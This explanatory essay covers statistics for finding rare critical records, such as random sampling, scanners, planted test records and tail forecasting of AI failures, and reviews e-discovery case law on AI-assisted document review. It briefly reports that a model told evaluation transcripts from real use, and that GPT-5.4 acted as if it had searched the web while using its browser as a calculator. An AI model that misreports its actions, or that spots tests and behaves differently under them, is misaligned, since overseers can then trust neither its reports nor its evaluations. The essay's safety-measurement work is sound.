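These figures treat the misses as independent. A classifier that ranks all spreadsheets low could miss a fact that appears in fifty of them. Roitblat also says that his analysis doesn't consider how important a topic is. He sets aside cases in which reviewers see a document without understanding it. In one bribery case, reviewers saw many documents that mentioned "chocolates" before lawyers realised that the word was code for a bribe.

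### Measuring a rate and finding an item

A random sample is a poor way to look for a rare record. If a collection of N documents contains K critical records, a random sample of n documents has roughly this chance of including at least one:

1 − (1 − n/N)ᴷ

With 10 critical records among 1,000,000 documents, a sample of 3,000 has a 3% chance of including any of them. The table gives the sample size needed for a 95% chance.

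| Critical records among 1,000,000 | Sample needed for a 95% chance of including one |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 950,000 |
| 10 | about 259,000 |
| 100 | about 29,500 |
| 1,000 | about 3,000 |

One person working full time and reading a document a minute would need more than two years to get through 259,000 documents, and would also have to recognise the critical record on seeing it.

The last row of the table is the rule of three, used without proof in the discussion of elusion tests. If a share p of the records is critical, the chance that a random sample of n contains none is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. Setting this equal to 5% gives pn = 2.996, or about 3. A sample with no critical records therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, any rate above 3/n. For a sample of 3,000, the limit is 0.1%, so a collection of a million could still contain 1,000 critical records.

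A lawyer who reads 3,000 random documents and finds no critical records can fairly state that such records make up at most 0.1% of the collection, but not that there are none. The sample needed to estimate that rate barely grows with the collection, but the work of finding a particular record grows in proportion to it, because someone may have to search nearly everything. A search that finds nothing proves that no critical record exists only if it covered the whole collection and the reader made no mistakes.

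People who test AI models use different methods for these two tasks. In red teaming, testers look for prompts that make a model misbehave. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, point out that this can expose severe failures but doesn't measure how often they occur, because the testers favour prompts that cause them.

OpenAI has tried to measure rates directly. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and counted the bad replies. They acknowledge that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. Its chance of appearing is about 10%.

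### A million false alarms

If a sample is too small to catch rare records, software can check every record instead. Suppose 1,000 of a billion chatbot conversations are harmful, and a scanner (a program or language-model prompt that checks for a stated pattern) catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 950 harmful conversations and about 1,000,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one in a thousand flagged conversations would be harmful. A person would need more than eight years to read them all.

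The scanner is wrong about only one harmless conversation in a thousand, but harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by a million to one. For half its alarms to be true, it could wrongly flag only about one harmless conversation in a million. The general rule is:

odds that a flagged record is harmful = odds before the scan × (share of harmful records flagged ÷ share of harmless records flagged)

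Here the scan multiplies the odds by 950, from one in a million to about one in a thousand.

A second stage of review can further raise the proportion of flagged conversations that are harmful. Suppose a more expensive language model reads each flagged conversation in full, keeps 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly keeps 1% of the harmless ones. That leaves 855 true alarms and 10,000 false ones, which a person could read in about 180 hours. The extra stage lowers recall from 95% to 85.5% (95% × 90%), just as a cull lowers the recall of the review that follows it. It also can't recover the 50 harmful conversations that the scanner missed, because it only receives flagged ones.

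The estimate of 10,000 false alarms assumes that the second reader is no more likely to make a mistake on conversations the scanner wrongly flagged than on any others. Suppose instead that 200,000 of the million false alarms come from people writing crime fiction, and that the scanner and the second reader both mistake fiction for real plans.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Share harmful |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
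| All conversations | 1,000 | 999,999,000 | 0.0001% |
| Flagged by the scanner | 950 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| Kept by a second reader with independent errors | 855 | 10,000 | 7.9% |
| Kept by a second reader that also mistakes fiction | 855 | 208,000 | 0.4% |

The second reader now removes about four-fifths of the false alarms instead of 99%.

Shared blind spots also matter when two scanners each check every conversation and an alarm from either is enough to flag it. If each scanner independently misses 5% of harmful conversations, together they miss 0.25%, or two or three out of 1,000. But if both miss the same 50 because those conversations are in a language neither model reads well, the second scanner catches nothing that the first missed. Two prompts given to the same model are especially likely to share weaknesses. A team can check for this overlap by testing the second scanner on conversations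 the first got wrong, since its score on ordinary conversations won't reveal it.

### Sampling where the risk is higher

A team that has to rely on people can still improve its odds by dividing the collection into groups, called strata, and sampling the riskier ones more heavily. Suppose lawyers focus on five executives and a two-month period, which together account for 20,000 of the million documents and contain 8 of the 10 critical records. If they read 2,500 documents from this group and 500 from the rest, their chance of drawing at least one critical record is 66%, compared with 3% for a simple random sample of the same size. Auditors use a related method, monetary unit sampling, which gives larger amounts a greater chance of selection.

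The lawyers can still estimate the total if they draw at random within each group and weight each critical record they find by the number of documents it represents. Each document drawn from the risky group stands for 8, and each drawn from the rest stands for 1,960, so a single critical record from the rest would dominate the estimate. If they find none there, the rate in that group could still be as high as 0.6% by the rule of three, or nearly 5,900 records.

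Risk-weighted sampling works only if the lawyers are roughly right about where the risk is. If all ten records belonged to a sixth executive, the chance of drawing one would fall to about 0.5%. Reading some documents from the low-risk group can reveal a large error, but not a small one.

Williams and colleagues suggest the same approach for rare AI failures, choosing conversations that are more likely to go wrong and then correcting for the bias. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies it to the answers a model might give to one question. The method alters the model's internal signals to make an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often. It then reduces the weight of each harmful answer according to how much more likely the unsafe version was than the original to produce it.

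With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 samples from the original model would have only a 5% chance of including even one harmful answer. But if the original model fails in a way that the unsafe version rarely does, the estimate is likely to be too low.

### Searches led by a hypothesis

An investigator who has a theory about who knew what, and when, can look directly for the records that should exist if the theory is true. A patent case between the chipmakers Qualcomm and Broadcom depended on whether Qualcomm had taken part in a standards group, the Joint Video Team, while the group was writing a video standard in 2002 and early 2003. If it had, it could not enforce its patents against companies that used the standard. Qualcomm denied taking part, and two company witnesses whose computers it had not searched gave false testimony supporting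 the denial.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendant's Motion for Sanctions* (2008) describes how the evidence emerged. Broadcom had a December 2002 membership list for the avc_ce mailing list, which included the address of Viji Raveendran, a Qualcomm employee. During the trial in January 2007, one of Qualcomm's lawyers was preparing her to testify when he found an August 2002 email welcoming her to the mailing list. A search of her laptop for "avc_ce" then found 21 emails that Qualcomm had never produced.

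Qualcomm's lawyers decided to withhold the emails and handed them over only after Raveendran admitted under cross-examination that she had received messages from the list. Later searches found more than 46,000 relevant documents, according to *Qualcomm v. Broadcom*, a law firm's account. Qualcomm had already produced over a million pages that the court described as "marginally relevant". The trial judge ruled that the company had given up its right to enforce the patents.

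Searching one laptop for a single term succeeded because the lawyer already knew a person, a period and the name of a mailing list. Investigators can build such a search by asking what else a suspected event would have produced, such as an invitation, a travel claim or a reply. They should also vary their clues. A search for emails addressed to Rubin would have missed all nine of Lindholm's drafts because the address field was blank, but a search of everything Lindholm's computer saved in the week after he met Google's lawyers would have included them.

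This method assumes that the investigator's theory is at least partly right and that the event left a written trace. It fails when nobody has thought of the right question. The investigator may also stop too soon, because the first documents that fit the theory seem conclusive. Someone else on the team can guard against this by searching for evidence against the theory.

### Looking for anomalies

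Anomaly detection does not require a theory of the case. The software learns the usual pattern of a collection, such as who writes to whom, at what hours and in what words, and ranks records by how far they depart from it. It might flag an executive who starts writing to a junior accountant at midnight, or two people whose daily emails stop for a week. It might also have flagged employees of a medical device company who wrote repeatedly about chocolates.

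Flagging unusual records works only if the critical records are unusual and most of the collection is harmless. If a company paid bribes every month for years, the payments are part of the usual pattern. A critical email that reads "Yes, go ahead" also looks like thousands of others. False alarms are a problem too, because most unusual records are harmless. If the software flags the strangest 0.1% of a million documents, people have only 1,000 to read, but many may be holiday greetings or damaged files.

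### Planted test records

A scanner's 95% catch rate is hard to measure when harmful records are rare. If one conversation in a million is harmful, a random sample of 3 million would contain about three harmful ones, too few to measure that rate. A team can instead plant known examples in the collection and count how many the scanner or human reader finds.

The rule of three applies here too. If a search finds all of 30 planted records, the team can be 95% confident that the search misses at most about 10% of records like them. To lower that limit to 5%, the search has to find all of about 60 planted records. These percentages measure the search's ability to find such records, not whether the collection contains any real ones.

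The planted records must resemble the real ones, which is difficult because nobody has seen the real ones yet. If a team plants an obvious confession to fraud, the test shows only whether the scanner can find obvious confessions. If the same language model writes the planted records and searches for them, it may detect its own phrasing and do better than it would on real messages.

A model can also recognize a test by its format. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to tell tests from real use, it correctly labeled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from traditional AI evaluations and mislabeled only about 5% of real conversations as tests. The safest planted records are therefore altered copies of real ones from earlier cases, spread across different file types, languages and writing styles. Some should have features that software handles badly, such as Lindholm's blank address field.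 The team should plant them only in a working copy and keep a list, so that nobody later mistakes one for evidence.

### Extrapolating from the tail

Researchers can sometimes forecast AI failures too rare to have appeared in any test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a model can answer the same query differently each time. A query that the model refuses in one attempt might produce dangerous instructions once in 10,000 attempts. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability. It shows how close a query came to causing a failure even if none occurred.

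They measure the elicitation probabilities of perhaps 1,000 queries and use the ten highest to fit a curve:

−log Q(n) = k × n^(−c)

One query in n has an elicitation probability of at least Q(n), and k and c come from the fit. The curve is from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has gone from −6 to −4, shrinking in size by a third, and the curve predicts that it will shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries.

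| One query in | Has an elicitation probability of at least | |
|---:|---:|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the queries instead of only the most dangerous ones, was too low 72% of the time. Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact wording, which is quick to calculate but leaves out other ways a model could give the same instructions.

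A forecast based on only ten values can vary considerably between samples. If none of the sampled queries comes close to causing the worst kind of failure, the curve will not reflect it. The largest forecasts covered a thousandfold increase in queries, while a widely used model may receive billions of queries. The method also assumes that future queries will resemble the tested ones, but attackers change their approach when a model refuses.

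Differences between test and real conditions can matter just as much. Williams and colleagues used simulation rather than extrapolation to predict how often GPT-5.4 would misuse its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000, mainly because the simulated environment did not match the real one.

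Eshra and colleagues estimate the probability of rare behaviour in steps instead of extending a curve. For example, their software finds the worst tenth of responses, generates prompts similar to those that produced them, and then finds the worst tenth of the new responses. Three such steps reach behaviour with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. They used as few as 200 model responses to estimate how often models produce extremely long answers. The prompts come from an artificial mixture of words, so the results are useful for comparing models but do not show how often real users would encounter the behaviour.

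These methods require a system that researchers can query again. Nobody can rerun the week Lindholm wrote his email to see how often he would have written it, so a search of past records still depends on finding the document itself.

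## What courts make the searching party disclose

The requesting party does not hold the files, so it cannot run an elusion test or plant test records in them. It learns how well the search went only if the producing party shares that information, voluntarily or by court order. The first American judge to approve predictive coding encouraged extensive disclosure. Later decisions have mostly left the two sides to agree on what to share.

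### Da Silva Moore

In 2011 five women sued the advertising group Publicis and its American public relations subsidiary, MSL, alleging that the company kept women in junior jobs. MSL wanted to use predictive coding to search about three million emails. The plaintiffs accepted the technology but objected to how MSL planned to use it. The dispute went to Andrew Peck, a magistrate judge, who handles pretrial matters for a district judge. Peck had recently written an article recommending predictive coding.

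In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe et al*, Peck (2012) recounts telling MSL at an early hearing that it would have to give the plaintiffs its seed set, including the documents it had marked irrelevant, so that they could tell whether it had trained the software badly. MSL proposed to review and produce only the 40,000 top-ranked documents, at an estimated cost of $200,000. Peck called this a "pig in a poke" because nobody yet knew how many relevant documents would fall below the cut-off.

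Under the protocol Peck approved, MSL's senior lawyers labelled a random sample of 2,399 emails. They added emails they chose using their own judgement, the top fifty results of various keyword searches, and 4,000 documents found with the plaintiffs' keywords. The software would then go through seven rounds of training, and the lawyers would check at least 500 documents in each. Peck reserved the right to order more rounds if the software had not stabilised. Finally, the lawyers would read a random sample of 2,399 documents that the software had rejected.

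MSL promised to show the plaintiffs every non-privileged document it read in these steps, relevant or not, along with the label it gave each one. Not counting the results of MSL's own keyword searches, that came to about 12,000 documents, or 0.4% of the collection.

The plaintiffs still objected, arguing that Rule 26(g) of the federal rules required MSL's lawyers to certify that the production was complete. Peck replied that the requirement to certify completeness applies only to initial disclosures, in which each side lists its own evidence. Lawyers who sign a response to a document request certify that, after a reasonable inquiry, they believe it is consistent with the rules, has no improper purpose and is not unduly burdensome. He wrote that no lawyer could honestly certify that a search of three million emails was complete.

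The plaintiffs also invoked the rule that keeps unreliable expert testimony out of a trial. Peck held that the rule did not apply, because a court decides whether to admit an email based on the email itself, regardless of how someone found it.

The plaintiffs' best objection was that the protocol set no limit on how many relevant documents the final sample could contain. Peck thought it was too early to set one, because a single "hot" document might require more training, while several that added nothing new might not matter. But this let MSL see its results before arguing for a limit. The sample was also small. Even if it contained no relevant emails, as many as 3,750 could remain among the three million.

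In April 2012 the district judge, Andrew Carter, upheld Peck's rulings under a deferential standard that let him overturn them only if they were clearly wrong. According to eDiscovery Law's *District Court Judge Adopts Orders Approving Use of Predictive Coding*, Carter called the worries about reliability premature and said the plaintiffs could return if the method failed.

Peck wrote that MSL's openness had made the software easier to approve. He "highly" recommended that other lawyers consider similar openness, but he did not hold that the rules required it.

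### The producing party's choice

Two later opinions by Peck gave the producing party more control. In *Rio Tinto v. Vale* (2015), a dispute between mining companies, he wrote that settled law let a producing party use TAR if it wished. Judges still disagreed about whether that party had to reveal its seed set. Peck noted that the requesting party could check the work in other ways, such as an estimate of recall at the end, a sample of the rejected documents or a search for gaps in the production. He also warned against holding TAR to a higher standard than keyword searches or manual review, because lawyers would avoid it if they expected to spend the savings arguing about it in court.

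In *Hyles v. New York City* (2016), a discrimination case, the plaintiff wanted the city to use TAR instead of keywords. Peck agreed that TAR was generally the better method but refused to impose it, because the party that holds the records is normally best placed to decide how to search them. He said that refusing to use TAR might one day be unreasonable.

England's High Court first approved predictive coding in *Pyrrho v. MWB* (2016), drawing partly on *Da Silva Moore*. More than three million documents remained after duplicates were removed, and both sides had agreed to use the software. In December 2025, an English tribunal considered newer tools in *Gormsen v. Meta*. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn’s Relativity aiR workflow as TAR*, the tribunal neither required nor prohibited AI-assisted review, and it had in mind software that assists human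 reviewers under rigorous checks.

### Schulte v. LinkedIn

The first American ruling on LLM review came in an antitrust class action by subscribers to LinkedIn Premium, who say the company monopolised its market and overcharged them. An interim order on electronic records, based on terms the parties had negotiated in 2023, required each side to disclose whether it planned to use TAR to filter out non-responsive documents.

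On 15 May 2026 LinkedIn gave the plaintiffs 25 search strings that it would run on the files of 19 custodians. Relativity's aiR would then review the 204,444 documents that matched. When the plaintiffs asked for more information, LinkedIn said that it had used no seed or training set, that aiR would make the final decisions on responsiveness, and that people would check samples from each category of aiR's answers.

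The plaintiffs asked the court to prohibit the search strings, make LinkedIn run aiR on all the custodians' files, and compel it to disclose how well the review had worked. Favro's *“Search, Forward” with AI* reproduces the eight items they requested in a letter to the court.

| What the plaintiffs asked for | What it could have revealed |
|---|---|
| Recall, precision and elusion, with 95% confidence intervals | How much the review missed, and how uncertain the estimates were |
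| Richness and the size of the validation sample | Whether a low elusion figure meant anything |
| Whether "borderline" documents counted as relevant | Which standard the recall figure used |
| Whether reviewers saw aiR's predictions while labelling | Whether aiR could have swayed the people checking it |
| The number and job titles of the reviewers | Whose judgement served as the reference |
| The error rate, and what happened to files aiR could not analyse | Whether images and damaged files had dropped out |
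| How often human checks withheld documents or reversed decisions | How often people disagreed with aiR |
| Separate results for each new batch of records | Whether aiR did worse on one source, such as Slack messages |

On 30 June Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused all three requests. The plaintiffs had argued that search strings would "artificially reduce" the number of documents aiR reviewed. But they had not shown that these 25 strings were too narrow, and had raised no concerns when LinkedIn disclosed them. Beeler relied on earlier decisions that allowed a party to cull documents with search terms before using TAR. She also considered the burden, since two custodians alone had about 800 gigabytes of files. She ordered the two sides to discuss the strings within 21 days, and the plaintiffs could return to court if they failed to agree on changes.

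Beeler refused the request for the performance figures for two reasons. First, the interim order required LinkedIn only to disclose that it was using TAR, and LinkedIn had done so and answered further questions. Second, the request was "discovery on discovery", an inquiry into how the other side searched its files rather than into the facts of the case. Quoting *Taylor v. Google*, a 2024 decision from the same court, she held that a party can get this only by showing a "specific deficiency" in what it received. The plaintiffs had pointed only to the figure of 204,444, which she wrote "alone does not warrant the requested discovery on discovery" (quoted in eDiscovery Today, *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant’s Use of Relativity aiR Denied*, 2026).

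She was right about the number. No one can tell from the count whether a collection of several terabytes contains 204,444 documents worth reviewing or far more. The plaintiffs would have had a stronger case if they had asked for a random sample of the documents that the search strings excluded.

Peck has since retired as a judge and now practises law. In *Court greenlights generative AI for document review*, Peck and Reema Holz (2026) call *Schulte* the first federal decision to accept generative AI for final decisions on responsiveness. But the plaintiffs never challenged that use of aiR, and Beeler had no estimate of its recall, so her order does not show whether aiR worked well on LinkedIn's documents. It also does not bind other courts. By early August ComplexDiscovery had found no further order on the search strings, and it reported no objection filed with the district judge.

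### The argument over discovery on discovery

Critics mainly object that the rule is circular. The requesting party must point to a specific deficiency before it can see the error figures, but those figures may be the only evidence of the deficiency. As ComplexDiscovery observes, only the producing party has the data needed to measure elusion.

A requesting party can sometimes find other evidence that documents are missing. The production may contain a reply to an email that is itself missing, or nothing from an executive who attended every meeting. Other people may also have copies. Suppose the plaintiffs obtained 20 relevant emails from a company that had negotiated with LinkedIn. If all 20 should have been in the searched mailboxes and LinkedIn's production contained only 12, that would suggest a recall of 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 36% to 81%. This estimate would reflect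 emails missed by the search strings as well as by aiR, and the eight missing emails would be a specific deficiency.

This check works poorly for messages that never left the company. Nobody outside Google had a copy of Lindholm's email about Java licences. A search might also find routine correspondence with outsiders far more reliably than a frank exchange between two engineers. So the critics are right about internal records, which are often the most damaging.

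Defenders of the rule point to cost. Holland & Knight (2026) argue that discovery still costs money with generative AI because companies have to collect and store huge amounts of data. That is a good reason not to make LinkedIn run aiR on several terabytes, but a weaker reason to withhold an estimate of recall. LinkedIn's reviewers were already reading samples from each category, and if they drew those samples at random, calculating recall and elusion would take minutes.

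The greater expense would come afterwards, when the other side disputed the sample size, the treatment of borderline documents and the reviewers' labels. Compulsory disclosure could also discourage companies from estimating recall, since a company without an estimate has no poor result to disclose. A court can avoid this by requiring companies to test their searches as well as disclose the results, as Gilbert did in the chicken price-fixing case.

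Some lawyers defend the rule as equal treatment. Toal, Chepiga and Gotler (2026), in *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles*, stress that a party seeking an audit must make the same concrete showing whatever technology the other side used. A company that hires contract lawyers to read everything doesn't normally have to report their error rate, although the Verizon study suggests it can be very high. But equal treatment could just as well mean testing both kinds of review, as Gilbert's protocol did.

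Rule 26(g) gives the requesting party some protection, because the court must sanction a lawyer who signs without a reasonable inquiry and without substantial justification. But someone first has to discover the problem, and in the Qualcomm case that happened only by chance, during the trial. The threat of sanctions probably does more to deter deliberate concealment than to reveal a poor prompt that everyone believed was working.

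ComplexDiscovery argues that when an LLM reviews the documents and no person reads most of them, the lawyer's reasonable inquiry consists largely of designing the prompts, drawing samples and keeping records of validation. Peck and Holz likewise regard recall, precision and elusion as important parts of a defensible review. The requesting party then cannot see most of the evidence that would justify the lawyer's signature.

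The parties can also agree on disclosure in advance, as WilmerHale's *Old Rules, New Tools* (2026) recommends. The parties in *James v. Cerebras Systems*, in the same federal district, did so in a protocol that Favro dates to 7 July 2026, a week after Beeler signed her order. ACEDS's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) reports that they agreed to share their prompts, validation calculations and elusion rates. A party that used search terms to exclude documents before using AI would also let the other side sample those documents.

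*Cerebras* gives AI review its own rules and *Schulte* treats it as TAR, but this is less of a split than ACEDS suggests. A judge who enters terms that both sides accepted has not decided what the law requires when they disagree.

Negotiation works best when each side has many records and wants disclosure from the other. Subscribers suing LinkedIn have few documents and little to offer in return. The *Schulte* parties had also agreed on their terms before either was thinking about AI review. The plaintiffs could have asked to amend those terms but did not, and LinkedIn had no obvious reason to agree.

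A sensible default would be for parties to disclose recall with its confidence interval, the sample size, and whether the people labelling the sample could see the software's answers, all once the review ends. They could withhold prompts, reviewers' names and irrelevant documents unless the results were poor. This would answer much of the criticism with modest burden, though the interval might be too wide to settle the argument when only a small share of the documents is relevant.

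### Seed sets and prompts as work product

The work-product rule protects material that lawyers and their clients prepare for litigation, and most strongly protects anything that reveals a lawyer's opinions or strategy. A recall estimate reveals almost nothing about either, but a seed set might. If a lawyer picked the training documents by hand, the selection could show which events the lawyer considered dangerous. A random sample involves no such selection, although its labels still show how the lawyer interpreted the request. In *Da Silva Moore*, MSL voluntarily shared both hand-picked and randomly sampled documents, so Peck did not have to decide whether the rule protected them.

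A year later, the judge in litigation over Biomet's hip implants refused to make the company identify its seed set. He held that the request went beyond what discovery allows, but he also criticised Biomet for not cooperating.

Prompts have a stronger claim to protection than most seed sets because they contain the lawyers' own words about the issues, the important people and what would count as evidence. They also determine what the requesting party receives. If a prompt defines "responsive" more narrowly than the request does, aiR could follow it perfectly and still leave out documents the requesting party was entitled to see. A recall estimate that used the same narrow definition would not reveal the omission.

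In May 2026, Thomas Farrish, a magistrate judge in Connecticut, ordered disclosure of the AI prompts that the plaintiff's expert, Naomi Oreskes, had used in *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell* to select documents from Shell's production for closer analysis. Arnold & Porter's *Court Rules Expert’s AI Prompts Are Fair Game Under Rule 26* (2026) explains that Farrish considered this selection part of her method, which Shell was entitled to examine. He also rejected the argument that an agreement protecting expert notes and drafts covered the prompts. ACEDS notes that the ruling's influence will depend on whether it survives district court review.

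That reasoning does not easily apply to document review. An expert asks the court to rely on her conclusions, so her opponents need to test how she reached them, but a lawyer who runs a review does not testify. Favro's *Court Issues Production Order for AI Search Prompts* describes the decision as narrowly focused on experts. In two other cases that ACEDS lists, *Warner v. Gilbarco* and *Morgan v. V2X*, courts protected prompts that litigants had written themselves. In *United States v. Heppner*, however, a litigant lost that protection by using an AI tool outside the attorney-client relationship.

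None of these cases concerned prompts that lawyers wrote to decide which documents the other side would receive. *Schulte* doesn't settle whether such prompts must be disclosed either, because LinkedIn's prompts were not among the eight items in the plaintiffs' letter. Kelly Twigger explains on her podcast about discovery that the protocol in *Cerebras* does require a party to disclose its prompts if it uses AI to choose which documents to produce.

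Lawyers could make a compromise easier by splitting the prompt in two. One part would define what counts as responsive, and the other would contain their notes on key people, code names and theories of the case. The producing party could disclose the definition and keep the notes private. If the other side suspected that the notes also narrowed the search, a judge could read them without showing them to anyone else.

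## Handling a document dump

In a document dump, one party gives the other so much material, so late or in such disorder, that the important records are practically hidden. JD Supra describes a plaintiff in *Flynn v. Love* who answered a request by offering 30 boxes of documents for inspection in a storage shed, without saying where the shed was.

### Burying evidence and over-producing

A low share of relevant documents is weak evidence that the producing party meant to hide something, because oversized productions often have innocent causes. A lawyer who leaves out a responsive document risks sanctions, while one who includes an irrelevant document usually risks only a complaint, so lawyers have reason to include doubtful documents. Software set for high recall also returns many irrelevant documents. In the Redgrave study, aiR returned about five irrelevant documents for every two responsive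 ones, though nobody was trying to hide anything.

The receiver can learn more by comparing what the producing party handed over with what it kept. If that party's lawyers work from a searchable database that shows the sender, date and folder of every email, but the other side gets only page images, someone chose to leave that information out. Neighbouring records normally come from the same person or folder, so a production that jumps between people and years on every page has probably lost its original order. Software can scramble files by accident, so the receiver should ask how the party exported them.

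Timing is harder to interpret. Suppose the last tenth of a production, delivered a week before a deadline, contains eight of the ten most damaging documents. If each document had been equally likely to arrive at any point in the production, the chance of this would be less than one in a million. But lawyers often hold back sensitive documents for closer review, which would produce the same pattern without any plan to bury them.

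Internal messages are the best evidence of intent, but the party receiving the documents rarely gets them. In 1988 a lawyer for the cigarette company R. J. Reynolds wrote that the company won cases by making the other side spend all its money. Omissions matter too. Qualcomm's million pages of marginal documents looked much worse once the court learned that the company had withheld relevant emails.

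### Rule 34 and the duty to organise

Federal Rule 34(b)(2)(E) lets the producing party either hand over documents "as they are kept in the usual course of business" or organise and label them to match the categories in the request. If the request doesn't specify a form for electronic records, the party must supply them as it ordinarily maintains them or in a reasonably usable form.

In *Venture Corp. v. Barrett* (2014), a California case, Venture produced about 41,000 pages that met neither requirement. Magistrate Judge Paul Grewal described a document dump as "at best inefficient and at worst a tactic to work over the requesting party". According to Past Paper Hero's *Venture Corp. Ltd. v. Barrett*, he required Venture either to label the documents by request or to explain who had held them and how they were organised. Venture also had to supply load files, which contain each document's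 searchable text and metadata, such as author and date.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission lost a similar argument in 2009, in a fraud case against the former White House budget director David Stockman. In response to his 54 specific requests, the commission offered him its investigative databases as it kept them. *Recent Decisions Limit “Usual Course” Production Under Rule 34* (2009) records his objection that this was a document dump. Judge Shira Scheindlin agreed that the commission could not rely on the usual-course option for an investigative file, and ordered it to hand over folders that its lawyers had already sorted.

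The court in *Money Mailer LLC v. Wade Brewer* (2020) wrote more generally that a party may not force its opponent "to rummage through piles of paper in search of what is relevant". But courts don't always require labels. In a 2024 ruling that eDiscovery Today describes, Judge Dudek held that defendants who produced emails with their metadata did not have to match each one to a request. Judges still disagree about whether the duty to organise applies to electronic files. *Document Correlation* (Berman, 2025) presents *MuniCap v. Wilson*, decided in October 2025, as the latest ruling in this dispute.

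Dudek's approach makes sense for email, because a receiver with the metadata can sort a million messages by sender or date in seconds. It makes less sense for scanned paper, because a loose page may mean little without the folder it came from, and software can't restore the original order if nobody recorded it.

### Skilling and criminal cases

Criminal defendants have a stronger claim to help. Under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), prosecutors must disclose evidence that favours the defence and could affect the outcome. Jeffrey Skilling, the former chief executive of Enron, argued that prosecutors had broken this rule by burying such evidence in an enormous "open file", the collection they let the defence search. Before the trial, the defendants said the file held more than 80 million pages, according to *United States v. Causey*. By the time of Skilling's appeal, it had grown to several hundred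 million pages.

Skilling said that reading the file would have taken scores of lawyers several years of round-the-clock work. If anything, this was an underestimate. At a page a minute, 60 people reading day and night would need more than nine years to read 300 million pages.

The Fifth Circuit rejected Skilling's argument in *United States v. Skilling* (2009). Prosecutors generally have no duty to point out favourable evidence within a larger mass of disclosed documents. These prosecutors had made the file searchable and supplied indexes, a set of "hot documents" and access to databases from other Enron cases. The judges thought the prosecutors were no better placed than Skilling to find anything favourable, and saw no evidence that the prosecutors had found something and hidden it.

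Under *Skilling*, volume alone does not amount to suppressing evidence. The court said the result might be different if prosecutors padded a file with pointless material, made it unduly difficult to use, or knowingly hid favourable evidence in it. The defence will struggle to prove that prosecutors knowingly hid evidence, and prosecutors who never look for favourable evidence will not know of any.

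The Sixth Circuit took a similar view in *United States v. Warshak* (2010), but some trial judges have required more. In *United States v. Salyer* (2010), a California magistrate judge ordered prosecutors to identify favourable evidence they knew about, partly because the defendant was in jail and had a small legal team. Judge Paul Friedman issued a similar order in *United States v. Saffarinia* (2020), where prosecutors had produced millions of pages.

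LLM review strengthens the case for such orders. If prosecutors use a language model to search a file for evidence of guilt, they can run a second prompt for evidence of innocence at little extra cost, and they would then know about whatever that search found.

### Three large collections

Minnesota and the insurer Blue Cross sued the main American cigarette companies in 1994. By the time they settled in 1998, the companies had filled depositories in Minneapolis and Guildford, England, with about 35 million pages. The plaintiffs' legal team read mostly paper, using indexes that the court had made the companies hand over from their own databases. The depositories did not contain everything that mattered, because the companies had withheld about 39,000 documents as privileged until the court ordered their release in 1998.

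Reporters on the Panama Papers faced much the same task, although the files were leaked and nobody had tried to bury anything in them. An anonymous source gave the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung about 11.5 million files from Mossack Fonseca, a Panamanian law firm that set up offshore companies. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) made the files searchable and shared them with about 370 reporters, who worked for roughly a year before publishing in April 2016. The files covered only one firm, so they could not show what its competitors' clients had done. The ICIJ also warns users of its public database to confirm identities, because many people share a name.

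The US Justice Department's release of its files on Jeffrey Epstein disclosed both too much and too little. Epstein, a financier, died in jail in 2019 while facing sex-trafficking charges. A law that President Trump signed on 19 November 2025 gave the department 30 days to publish its records, but it missed the deadline. On 30 January 2026 the department announced that it had released nearly 3.5 million pages in total. It credited more than 500 lawyers and other reviewers, and said it had "erred on the side of over-collecting". According to a sworn declaration, the reviewers used Everlaw, a legal review platform, but Raw Story's *DOJ’s 'egregious' Jeffrey Epstein redactions flagged by legal expert* (2026) notes that it was unclear whether they used its AI features.

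FOX 7 Austin's *Epstein files latest* (2026) reported that within days the department withdrew thousands of items after lawyers complained that faulty redactions had upended the lives of nearly 100 victims. Some documents showed a victim's first name and others the surname, according to WYSU (2026), so readers could combine them. Victims and their lawyers kept reporting nicknames and email addresses that the department then had to search for. Lawmakers from both parties who saw unredacted files told ABC News (2026) that the department had wrongly blacked out other passages.

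The department had not reviewed any foreign-language documents, saying its first-level reviewers could not practicably judge whether the law covered them. IBTimes UK's *Federal Appeals Court Rejects Trump DOJ's Bid to Halt Epstein Files Review* (2026) reports that a judge ordered the department to review them in June 2026 and that an appeals court refused to suspend the order in October. Survivors and advocacy groups put the number of these documents in the hundreds of thousands, but the department has given no count.

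The department warned that the files might include fake documents, since it had published relevant material that members of the public had sent to the FBI. A search for a famous name could therefore turn up an invented accusation in a genuine government release.

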